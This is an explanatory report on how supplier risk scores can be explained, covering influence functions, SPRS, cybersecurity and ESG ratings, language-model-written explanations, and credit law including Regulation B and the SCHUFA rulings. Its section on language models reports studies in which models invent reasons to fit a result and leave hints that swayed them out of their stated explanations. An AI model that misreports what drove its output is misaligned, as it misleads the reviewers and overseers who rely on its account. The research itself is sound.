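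When no past case matches exactly, someone has to define similarity. The simplest measure counts the inputs that differ. A supplier with all three marks differs by one input from a supplier with late delivery and late payment, and also by one from a supplier with late delivery and a high-risk country. The measure treats these two suppliers as equally close, although the model scores them 0.50 and 0.18. A measure based on the model's weights would put the two at different distances, but it would also carry over any mistakes in the model.

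Similar cases explain a model's calculation only if the model works by comparing cases. The invented model applies a formula without comparing the supplier to past ones, so the cases are evidence about the risk but don't show how the model reached its score. This evidence is incomplete because it includes only suppliers that reviewers approved despite the three marks, and those suppliers probably had something else in their favour.

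The method would not have caught the Velmar mistake either. The software would have searched for companies that pay late, because the record it used showed Velmar paying late. With the right record, it would have found the 50 past suppliers that scored 0.18, of which only ten failed.

### Tracing a score to its training data

A past case can also matter because the model learned from it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a tool from statistics to estimate how much one training case affects one prediction. The direct method is to remove the case, train the model again and compare the scores, but with thousands of cases this takes far too long. An influence function estimates the change from the model as it stands:

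change in *f*(*x*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training cases. ∇L(*z*) measures how the model's error on the removed case *z* changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇*f*(*x*) measures how the score of supplier *x* changes with each weight. H measures how sharply the average training error rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. A sharper rise means that a single case can shift the weights less.

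The simplest model scores every supplier in a group as the share of that group that failed. For the 50 suppliers with three marks, that share is 26/50, or 0.52. The formula then reduces to (*p* − *y*)/*n*, where *p* is the share that failed, *n* is the number of suppliers in the group, and *y* is 1 if the removed supplier failed and 0 if it didn't. Removing one failed supplier should change the score by −0.48/50, or −0.0096. The actual change, from 26/50 to 25/49, is −0.0098.

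If the group had only six suppliers and three failed, removing one failure would lower the score from 0.50 to 0.40. This answers one of the reviewer's original questions, how reliable the estimate is. A score deserves less trust if a single past supplier can move it by ten points rather than one point. The formula is less accurate here, as it predicts a fall of 8.3 points.

Influence functions are also useful for finding errors in training data. Koh and Liang deliberately mislabeled some of a spam filter's training emails and showed that checking the most influential emails first was an efficient way to find the mislabeled ones. A buyer could use the same approach to look for errors in the recorded outcomes of past suppliers.

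Looking at cases one at a time can hide the effect of a group. Removing any one of the ten suppliers with empty fields moves the score of 0.52 by about a point. Removing all ten raises it by 10.5 points, to 25/40 or 0.625, but the ten separate estimates add up to only 8.4 points. The estimates also assume a smooth model whose training has settled on a single best solution. Models built from decision trees are not smooth and need adapted versions of the method. For large neural networks, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates are often wrong.

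A more basic limit for a supplier reviewer is that influence functions trace a score to the cases that shaped the model. Velmar Fixings' invoices were in the file being scored, so a list of influential training cases would not have included them. These methods suit the model's developers, but the reviewer first needs a link to the supplier's own records.

### What SPRS shows a supplier

Among published supplier scores, SPRS comes closest to giving data-linked reasons. Its user guide for contractors (SPRS, 2023) describes a report in which each factor that has records links to them. A bar shows where the supplier's score lies within its colour band, along with the median and average for all suppliers. The report thus gives the facts, their values and a normal range. The effect of each record is harder to find, because the supplier has to calculate it from the manual and can't do so where the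 points depend on a ranking.

A supplier that disputes a record must provide objective evidence, such as a government receiving report, a contract amendment, or a signed and dated shipping document. A government official then upholds or denies the challenge. The supplier can challenge a record at most twice, and for some types of record it must go to the office that created them.

A new negative record does not count toward a supplier's score for the first 14 days. If the supplier challenges it within that time, it stays out of the score until the official decides. After that, the record counts even while a challenge is pending, and SPRS training material confirms that it continues to count until evidence supports a change. The guide makes suppliers responsible for monitoring their own accounts, so a small company that checks once a month could easily miss the 14-day window. Small companies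 received about 70% of the department's contracts, according to the 2023 rule.

The rules give purchasing officials less information. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4*, in force since 17 February 2026, provides that SPRS will display the reasons when it rates an item as high risk. It has no matching provision for when SPRS rates a supplier as high risk. It tells officials to treat a bidder without an assessment neither favourably nor unfavourably. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, and private buyers could copy it.

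Even this system can show two results for one company. SPRS's *Supplier Risk* states that the supplier report does not take into account whether a company is on an official list of qualified manufacturers, so a separate procurement report may differ. A supplier could check every record in the supplier report and still not understand what the official saw in the procurement report.

### Cybersecurity ratings

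Cybersecurity raters look for a company's weaknesses from outside, usually without its involvement. The rated companies soon complained. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017), JPMorgan's head of information security objected that the raters used proprietary methods and had not been open about how they created the ratings.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, responded in 2017 with principles that it developed with both sides. The Chamber says it modeled them on the American law on consumer credit reports. The published text, *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings finallist 1* (2022), lists 40 supporters, including JPMorgan and the rating companies BitSight and SecurityScorecard.

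Under the principles, a rated company may see its own rating and the data that changes it, and may challenge the rating even if it isn't a customer. Raters should mark a rating as disputed until they resolve the dispute. This is better than SPRS's practice in one respect, because buyers learn that the supplier disagrees while the dispute is still open. Other parts are weaker. Raters have to disclose where their data came from only "as requested and when feasible", and they don't have to publish weights. They have to warn their customers before changing a method, but the principles don't mention warning the companies they rate. The principles also set no penalty for ignoring them.

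Mistaken identity is a particular danger here because the records concern internet addresses and domain names, which a rater has to match to companies. Addresses and domains can change hands, so a weakness on a server that a supplier sold last year may still count against it. SecurityScorecard says users must be able to verify both its findings and its decisions about which company each finding belongs to. It also says it collects the vast majority of its data itself, which should leave fewer steps between a score and its source than when a rater resells someone else's data. Both statements are the company's own claims.

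The principles also bar raters from giving third parties sensitive information that could lead directly to a break-in. A buyer's reviewer may therefore learn only that the supplier has a serious weakness in a certain category. The supplier can see the details, so the reviewer's best course is to ask the supplier whether the finding is correct and what has been done about it.

### ESG ratings

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and buyers can use them to screen suppliers for problems such as pollution or poor working conditions. Rating agencies often score the same company differently. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

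They then sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three sources. Differences in what the agencies counted, such as whether to include lobbying, explained 38%. Differences in measurement explained 56%, since one agency might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in the weights given to each category explained only 6%. The study also found signs that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its judgment on individual categories.

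These figures suggest that publishing weights would do little to explain why two agencies disagree about a supplier. A reviewer would learn more from seeing which indicator each agency used and what value it recorded. The study covered large companies with ratings from all six agencies, and agencies may disagree even more about small suppliers that publish little about themselves.

EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026, requires these agencies to publish information about their methods and data sources, and to give more detail to subscribers and the companies they rate. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance ratings into one must disclose the weight of each. Before first rating a company, an agency must let the company point out factual errors. These rules should make it easier to see what a rating measures, but a description of data sources does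 not link a particular rating to the record behind it.

| | SPRS | Cybersecurity ratings under the 2017 principles | ESG ratings under the EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All ten factors published | Types of data disclosed | Methods published, with more detail for subscribers and rated companies |
| Weights | Points and formulas published | No specific duty | Weights of the three main parts |
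| Sources | Links to individual records | Origin disclosed on request "when feasible" | General description of sources |
| Correction | Two challenges per record, with evidence | Right to challenge, with disputed ratings marked | Chance to point out factual errors before the first rating |
| Force | Government rules | Voluntary | Law |

SPRS can disclose more partly because the government is both the buyer and the owner of most of the records. A commercial rater sells its data, so it has an obvious reason not to give away the records behind a score. But a private buyer also owns its delivery and inspection records, and it can link its scores to them.

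### How far buyers have tested any of this

There is little evidence that explanations of any kind help buyers judge suppliers. Shaheen, Torti and Bansal (2026), in *Explainable AI-Based Online Decision-Support System for Healthcare Supply Chain Risk Management*, present a hospital purchasing system that combines supplier dependability, variation in delivery times, uncertain demand and the importance of each medical product. They report that it can recognise and explain high-risk situations, but the design is conceptual and they assessed it on simulated scenarios. These tests can show that the software produces explanations, but not that hospital buyers would notice a wrong one.

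The literature review *Enabling explainable artificial intelligence capabilities in supply chain decision support making* assesses earlier systems mainly by whether they can predict, how many factors they consider and whether they can learn. None of these criteria measures whether buyers made better decisions. The review also warns that simple explanations can hide a system's faults and lead people to unfounded conclusions.

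A buyer could test data-linked reasons on its own staff at little cost. It could take old supplier files, put another company's payment record into some of them, and give half the reviewers a link to the source and the other half only the reason code. It could then compare how many of the planted errors each group found to see whether the links were worth building.

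## Explanations written by language models

Software can also present the reasons for a score as a paragraph written by a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A paragraph is easier to read than a bar chart, but how far a reviewer can rely on it depends on what information the language model had. Vendors can arrange this in three ways:

| The language model's task | What it receives | What its text can be checked against |
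|---|---|---|
| Put computed attributions into words | The attributions, usually with the supplier's data | The attributions, point by point |
| Explain another model's score | The supplier's data and the score | The scoring model, if the buyer can run it |
| Give both the score and the reasons | The supplier's data | Its own scores for similar suppliers |

The finished paragraphs can look identical, so a buyer has to ask the vendor which arrangement produced them.

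### Putting attributions into words

Suppose the software gives a language model the invented supplier's attributions of 1.6 for late payment, 1.4 for late delivery and 0.5 for the country. The model should write that all three raised the score and that late payment raised it most. A program can detect any explanation that differs from this.

Explaining a score is easy for a language model when it only has to copy a ranking of the inputs. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression and a more complex model made of decision trees on 39,239 LendingClub loans. For 500 loans, they ranked the 24 inputs by their contribution to each model's score and asked three language models to copy the rankings. They found one mistake in 3,000 outputs, where a language model wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years"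 in the name of an input. But the outputs were only lists, without sentences or any indication of whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

Pratama and Tseng audited a full narrative about a loan and found much worse errors. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Their scoring model put the probability of default at 94%. They gave a small language model the four strongest attributions, with their directions, and asked it for two or three sentences. They checked whether the text named only factors from that list, gave the right direction for each and mentioned the strongest.

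The narrative failed all three checks. It listed the applicant's age as a reason, although age was not on the list. It described age, income and the venture purpose as raising the risk, when all three had lowered it, and gave the correct direction only for home ownership. It omitted the size of the loan, which counted almost three times as much as any other factor.

This was a single narrative, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge. They suspect the language model relied on generalizations about credit, such as that venture loans are risky and high earners are safe. That could explain the mistake about the venture but not the one about income, because the generalization about high earners would have led to the right answer.

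Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, offer a better explanation for the income error and also measure how common such errors are. They took 100 people from each of four datasets, all with unfavourable predictions: German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and law school applicants. Five language models each wrote a narrative about every person, based on the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims, which the researchers compared with the originals. They also checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. For the German loan applicants, the narratives were right this often:

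| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Each narrative covers about three inputs, so the share of narratives with a mistake is higher than the share of wrong claims. At least 39% of GPT-4o mini's narratives gave a wrong direction for at least one input, and the share would be 78% if the errors were independent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding figures are 2% and 6%. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the language model, and if a vendor picks a small one to save money, most of the explanations it sells may contain a mistake.

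Across all four datasets, 86% of the wrong directions were points in the person's favour that the language models presented as reasons against them. Some of these points sounded unfavourable, such as having no checking account, which counted in the applicant's favour in the German data. In other cases, none of the three inputs supported the unfavourable result, and the language model invented a reason. Two of the models told students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. The same tendency to make the reasons fit the result would explain why a good income counted against the applicant in Pratama and Tseng's narrative.

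These errors can affect some groups more than others. Among the Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input in 37% of the narratives about women and 70% of those about men. It repeatedly described short work experience as a drawback when the scoring model had counted it as an advantage, and more of the women had short experience. Hiding a person's sex from the language model doesn't prevent this error. A similar bias against young companies could make explanations worse for new suppliers than for old ones.

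### Checking the text before anyone reads it

The software can check each narrative automatically because it already has the correct attributions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the narrative. A simple rule then compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch so that the system can correct the narrative.

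Another option is to have a second language model judge the whole explanation. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), between 59% and 77.8% of explanations were accurate without this check, depending on the model that wrote them. The best pair of writer and checker reached 95.21%, which still leaves about one explanation in 20 inaccurate. Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing any explanation that fails a check with text from a fixed template.

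A narrative can pass these checks and still mislead, because the checks compare it with the attributions and not with the supplier's records. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested a related problem with a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. They falsified the past consumption figures for 60 weeks, making winter use look too low and summer use too high. A language model then described the resulting attributions as if nothing were wrong. Two language models, standing in for human readers, classified each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They detected 30% of the falsified cases without the narrative and 15% with it.

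People might react differently from these artificial judges, and the task had little in common with supplier review. But the case of Velmar Fittings shows the danger. Its file contained the unpaid invoices of Velmar Fixings, and a language model that followed its instructions perfectly would have described them as Velmar Fittings' own, probably in confident prose.

### Explaining another model's score

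A vendor may skip the attributions, give a language model the supplier's data and the score, and ask it why the score is high. The language model then has no access to the calculation. For the invented supplier, it would have to guess that late payment and late delivery reinforce each other and that the supplier's country never determines whether it is referred.

Geng and colleagues tested this arrangement on the same loans. They gave the language models a borrower's 24 inputs and the predicted probability of default, and asked for the four inputs that had contributed most. They then measured how many of the four matched the correct list:

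| Language model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, two examples given | Decision trees | Decision trees, two examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17% on average. Half of the results without examples in the table are below that. Two worked examples helped, but even the best combination got only about two of the four inputs right.

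The correct lists for the logistic regression may partly explain the poor results. Geng and colleagues multiplied each input's weight by its value, which measures contributions from zero. Unless they had first rescaled the inputs, a credit score of 680 could rank high mainly because it is a large number. In one of their example rankings, the top two inputs are also the upper and lower ends of the same borrower's credit score range, so a language model that mentioned the credit score only once would lose a point. The lists for the decision trees came from SHAP, which doesn't measure from zero, but the results were little better, and mostly worse with examples.

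The wrong lists were probably plausible. A language model's training data includes a great deal about why borrowers default, so it can name sensible factors without any information about the scoring model. A reviewer with the same general knowledge would therefore find its answer convincing. Unless the vendor lets the buyer test the answer by rerunning the scoring model, the text is best treated as a second opinion on the supplier rather than an explanation of the score.

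### When the language model gives the score itself

A buyer could also give a supplier's file to a language model and ask for both a risk score and the reasons for it. The language model then can't misreport how a separate scoring model works, because there isn't one. But the reasons are more text generated by the same model, and they may not describe what determined the score.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such reasons help someone predict the model's other answers. They gave 18 language models cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Five other language models saw an answer and tried to predict what the first model would say about a similar case, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement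 possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that language models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. If so, a language model's account of its own score deserves more trust than its account of another model's score.

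A language model's explanation still doesn't deserve much trust. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. If the explanation for a supplier score states that the supplier's country made no difference, a buyer can test this the same way, by changing the country and asking the model again.

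*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four small language models on three tasks, including one relevant to supplier risk, predicting bankruptcy among 7,027 Polish companies. The researchers asked the models whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared the answers with SHAP values calculated from the models' own predictions. Average agreement across the three tasks ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that the models answered from the names of the inputs, since words such as "profit" suggest a direction.

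The result may not apply to better models, because these four could hardly predict bankruptcy. They rated a company that went bankrupt as riskier than one that didn't between 52% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also asked about each input in general, so the answers did not explain particular scores.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also described its own decisions inaccurately. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compared the importance that models claimed for each input with how much their decisions depended on it, and found a correlation of only 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across datasets, the claimed importance matched the real patterns in the data better than the models' behaviour did. The stated reasons were thus often more sensible than the decisions, so they are a poor way to spot a decision that was not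 sensible.

Researchers can also test a model's explanations by giving it a question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model follows the hint, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that models often failed to mention what had influenced them. For some kinds of hint, they mentioned it as little as 25% of the time.

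The models in that study were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the working of several such models with their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its working in 93.0% of cases, but in none of its answers. The figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. If a colleague has written "I wouldn't trust this firm" in a supplier's file, a language model might raise the risk score because of the note and then cite only late deliveries. A buyer should therefore keep the working and have someone look at it when a score seems odd, though even the working may leave things out.

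These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation can help predict most of a model's answers and still omit the one influence a reviewer would object to.

### Text that sounds like an explanation

Lukassen and colleagues tried to find out how much the content of an explanation matters to a reader's confidence. Two language models again took the place of readers and had to estimate how large the error in each electricity forecast was. They always saw the data, the attributions and the scoring model's general accuracy. In some cases they also saw a narrative, which was either the right one or one written for a different week:

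| Narrative | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither narrative made the estimates significantly more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text raised confidence, regardless of its content. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, because the effect of the wrong narrative fell just short of statistical significance, and the lack of a significant difference between the two narratives doesn't prove that they worked equally well.

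In another of their experiments, the judges became more confident when they had more to read. With only the data and the forecast, they were right 35.8% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.33. When they also had the attributions and accuracy figures, their confidence rose to 3.81 and their accuracy to 41.7%, though the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. With a narrative as well, their confidence was 3.92 and their accuracy was 39.2%.

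Lukassen and colleagues link these results to research on people. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) described people's response to uninformative justifications as "mindless". Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found that empty explanations of AI outputs satisfied users as much as useful ones did. A vendor's survey showing that reviewers like its explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are informative.

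An empty explanation of the Velmar referral might be: "Velmar Fittings has an elevated risk profile because several operational and financial indicators point to an increased likelihood of disruption." This means little more than that the risk is high because there are signs of high risk. It would fit any supplier the model refers, so a reviewer can show that it is empty by substituting another company's name. A longer version with a paragraph on each indicator could be just as empty.

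An informative explanation would be: "The model referred Velmar Fittings because it delivers late and pays its creditors late. The payment record comes from the credit agency's file for company number 55172, dated 3 March 2026. Without the late payments, the score would be 0.18 and there would be no referral." The claim about late payments is still false, but the reviewer can check it. Software could produce this explanation from a template, because every item in it is already in the buyer's data. A language model would be more useful for answering a reviewer's follow-up questions, provided that software looks up the facts and reruns the scoring model so that the answers aren't guesses.

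## What the law accepts as an explanation of a score

A private company that rejects a supplier because of a risk score usually has no legal duty to explain the decision. Lenders often must give reasons to the people they refuse, so most of the law on explaining scores comes from credit. That law still gives buyers a useful standard, because courts and regulators have had to decide when a reason is good enough.

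### Refused credit in the United States

Regulation B, the American lending rule, comes close to banning bare scores. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with its official commentary, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant its specific, principal reasons or tell them that they may ask for those reasons. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

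Suppose Velmar Fittings is a small firm applying for a loan from a bank that uses the invented model. "Your risk score is 0.62 and our limit is 0.40" would break the rule. "Payment record and delivery record" would probably satisfy it, because the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's own example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

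The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The lender's reasons must describe factors it actually scored and include every principal one, even if that factor's connection to creditworthiness is unclear. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so and can't substitute a reason that sounds more sensible.

The rule therefore requires a lender to name the factors it actually scored, but in very little detail. The lender need not give the value it used, its source or its date. If the bank refused Velmar Fittings because of the unpaid invoices of Velmar Fixings, "payment record" would correctly name the factor it scored and satisfy this part of the law. Velmar Fittings would at least know to check its credit file.

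A lender that gives accurate reasons still has some choice about which ones to give, because the commentary allows more than one way to select them. Two banks using the same model on the same applicant's file could therefore give different main reasons and both comply with the rule.

### When a person and a score decide together

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the score falls in a band between approval and refusal, and a person reviews the file and refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and what that person reviewed.

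The buyer's process resembles the grey band, since a score above 0.40 sends the supplier to a reviewer without rejecting it. If the buyer were a lender and a recent factory fire was a principal reason the reviewer refused Velmar, the lender would have to include the fire in the reasons it gave. The lender could comply only if reviewers wrote down what influenced them, preferably at the time.

Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a consumer's credit score from a credit bureau to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of enquiries. According to the commentary, this list doesn't replace the reasons for refusing the loan. The bureau's factors explain the bureau's score, and the lender may have refused for some other reason. German borrowers face the same problem when a bank feeds SCHUFA's data into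 its own model.

A lender that lacks enough information to decide may refuse an application as incomplete. But if it has enough information and evaluates the application, it can't give missing data as its reason for refusing. In the second invented supplier's case, the software filled empty fields with risky values, so a lender that refused this supplier for its "payment record" would be citing a record it doesn't have. The honest course would be to treat the application as incomplete and ask for the missing information, which the commentary allows.

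### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Some lenders use models too complex for them to tell which factors led to a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, that they may not use a model that makes this impossible, and that not understanding their own model is no defence.

A footnote in the circular covers post-hoc explanations, such as those produced by SHAP and LIME, though it names no method. The CFPB says these explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. Rudin makes a similar objection to explanations that imitate a model. The standard is demanding because different attribution methods often identify different inputs as the most important.

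A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), addresses whether lenders with complex models may rely on the checklists of common reasons in the CFPB's sample refusal letters when none of the listed reasons accurately describes the refusal. Under the regulation, which the first circular had already quoted, ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and did not argue that these two circulars misread the law. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

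The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, and the most important parts of the 2022 circular quote the regulation itself. The CFPB made large changes to Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the core changes, which concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, but not the reasons for a refusal. CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulation, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still includes the sample refusal letters for business credit.

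Enforcement has probably weakened, though. In the Federal Register notice, the CFPB says it is cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, and notes that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same duty as before but less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce it.

The same notice withdrew a 2021 advisory opinion on matching credit records to people by name alone. This mistake also put Velmar Fixings' invoices into Velmar Fittings' file, although the opinion concerned reports on consumers.

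Colorado will soon require more than Regulation B does. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027, banks must tell customers when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them. A bank that refuses a loan or an account must show the customer all the data that the AI used and offer a way to correct errors. This is much closer to a data-linked reason than what Regulation B requires. A customer who sees four unpaid invoices can object that they belong to someone else, which is harder to do when the stated reason is only "payment record".

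### Which businesses the American rule covers

Unlike most laws that grant a right to an explanation, Regulation B also protects companies. A 1988 law on women's business ownership led to a requirement that lenders tell business applicants of their right to written reasons (Federal Reserve Board, 1999). Firms with revenue of up to $1 million in the previous year have nearly the same rights as consumers, though the lender may phone to tell them of a refusal. Larger firms get a written statement of reasons only if they ask for it in writing within 60 days.

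The protection for larger firms may also be weaker in substance. The sentence that rules out a score alone as an explanation refers to the statement that consumers and small firms receive. For larger firms, the regulation mentions only "a written statement of the reasons", so it is less clear that a bank must give them any reason beyond a low score.

The regulation also covers trade credit, in which a seller lets a business customer pay later. If Velmar refuses to let a customer pay in 60 days because of the customer's risk score, the customer can demand written reasons. Velmar has no such right if the customer refuses to buy from it because of Velmar's risk score, since Velmar has not applied for credit. It would also lack this right if a finance company declined to buy its unpaid invoices (factoring), since the commentary treats that as a purchase, not a loan.

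### When producing a score counts as a decision

European law differs in that its rules depend on whether a machine took the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, largely forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. ZDFheute's *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch* explains that where such decisions do occur, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the significance and intended effects of the processing.

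Credit agencies could respond to such requests by saying that they only calculate scores and the bank decides. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered that argument in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret.

On 7 December 2023 the court ruled against the agency's view. According to *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, a paper by the German think tank cep, producing a score automatically can itself be an automated decision, provided that the recipient relies decisively on the score when granting a loan or signing a contract.

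The law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) summarises the court's reasoning. A poor SCHUFA score leads a bank to refuse a loan in nearly all cases, so the score affects the applicant much as a refusal would. Any other reading of the law would leave a gap in people's protection when several companies share the work, because the agency would owe no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

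Under the ruling, the way reviewers use a score can affect the applicant's right to an explanation. If a bank's staff accept nearly every recommendation, the score in effect determines the outcome, and the applicant can ask how the agency produced it. If the staff regularly depart from the score for good reasons, it may no longer be decisive. The applicant would then get a more careful decision but might lose this particular right to have the score explained. Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer note that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wants companies to explain the logic of every automated profile, even when the score isn't decisive, but that this view is disputed.

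### Why a formula is not enough

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian company (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), an article for people in debt, gives the main points of the ruling. People must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the assessment and how. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a complex formula alone is not enough. A company can instead show how different data would have changed the result.

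The invented model's formula, log-odds of −3.0 + 1.0L + 1.2P + 0.5C + 0.8LP, gives an analyst all the necessary information, but many business owners would learn nothing from it. They could understand "If you had paid your creditors on time, your score would have been 0.18 instead of 0.62" without any mathematics. That explanation is also faithful to the model, provided that someone has run the model with the changed value.

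This kind of explanation is a counterfactual, so the company can still mislead people by choosing which changes to show. For instance, the sentence about payment leaves out the fact that late payment alone would never have caused the referral.

The court also ruled that a company can't withhold all information by calling its method a trade secret. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* reports that if an explanation would reveal protected information, a data protection authority or a court must weigh the company's interests against the person's. American lenders have less need to claim trade secrecy because Regulation B doesn't require them to disclose weights or formulas.

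### The German rulings of October 2026

In 2023, four people invoked these rights to ask SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), SCHUFA sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and referred them to the internet for more. They sued and lost in the lower courts, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely agreed with them in 2025. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weight of the most important criteria. According to ZDFheute, the Dresden court's standard was that people must be able to check the score for plausibility and errors, but need not be able to reproduce it mathematically.

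On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the parts of the four judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The Dresden court had not established whether any company had relied decisively on the scores when it entered into, refused or ended a contract with the claimants. This special right to an explanation arises only if a company has made such a decision.

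That condition could have made the right almost useless, since applicants rarely know how a bank reached its decision. The court therefore eased the burden of proof. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this, perhaps with evidence that the bank refused for another reason.

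Some lower courts had been stricter. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) took the view that a claim to stop automated scoring fails unless the claimant can point to a decision that rested decisively on the score.

The Federal Court of Justice also considered SCHUFA's letters from 2023. Berliner Zeitung reports that those letters were not sufficient if the Dresden court finds that the claimants have the right. This part of the rulings bears most directly on bare confidence values, because a score, a rating level and a probability of payment all express the same estimate, and a table of all three contains no fact about the person that could be wrong.

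It is still undecided how much more SCHUFA would have to disclose. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* reports that the Dresden court must decide the extent of the right after the claimants have had a chance to correct defects in their claims.

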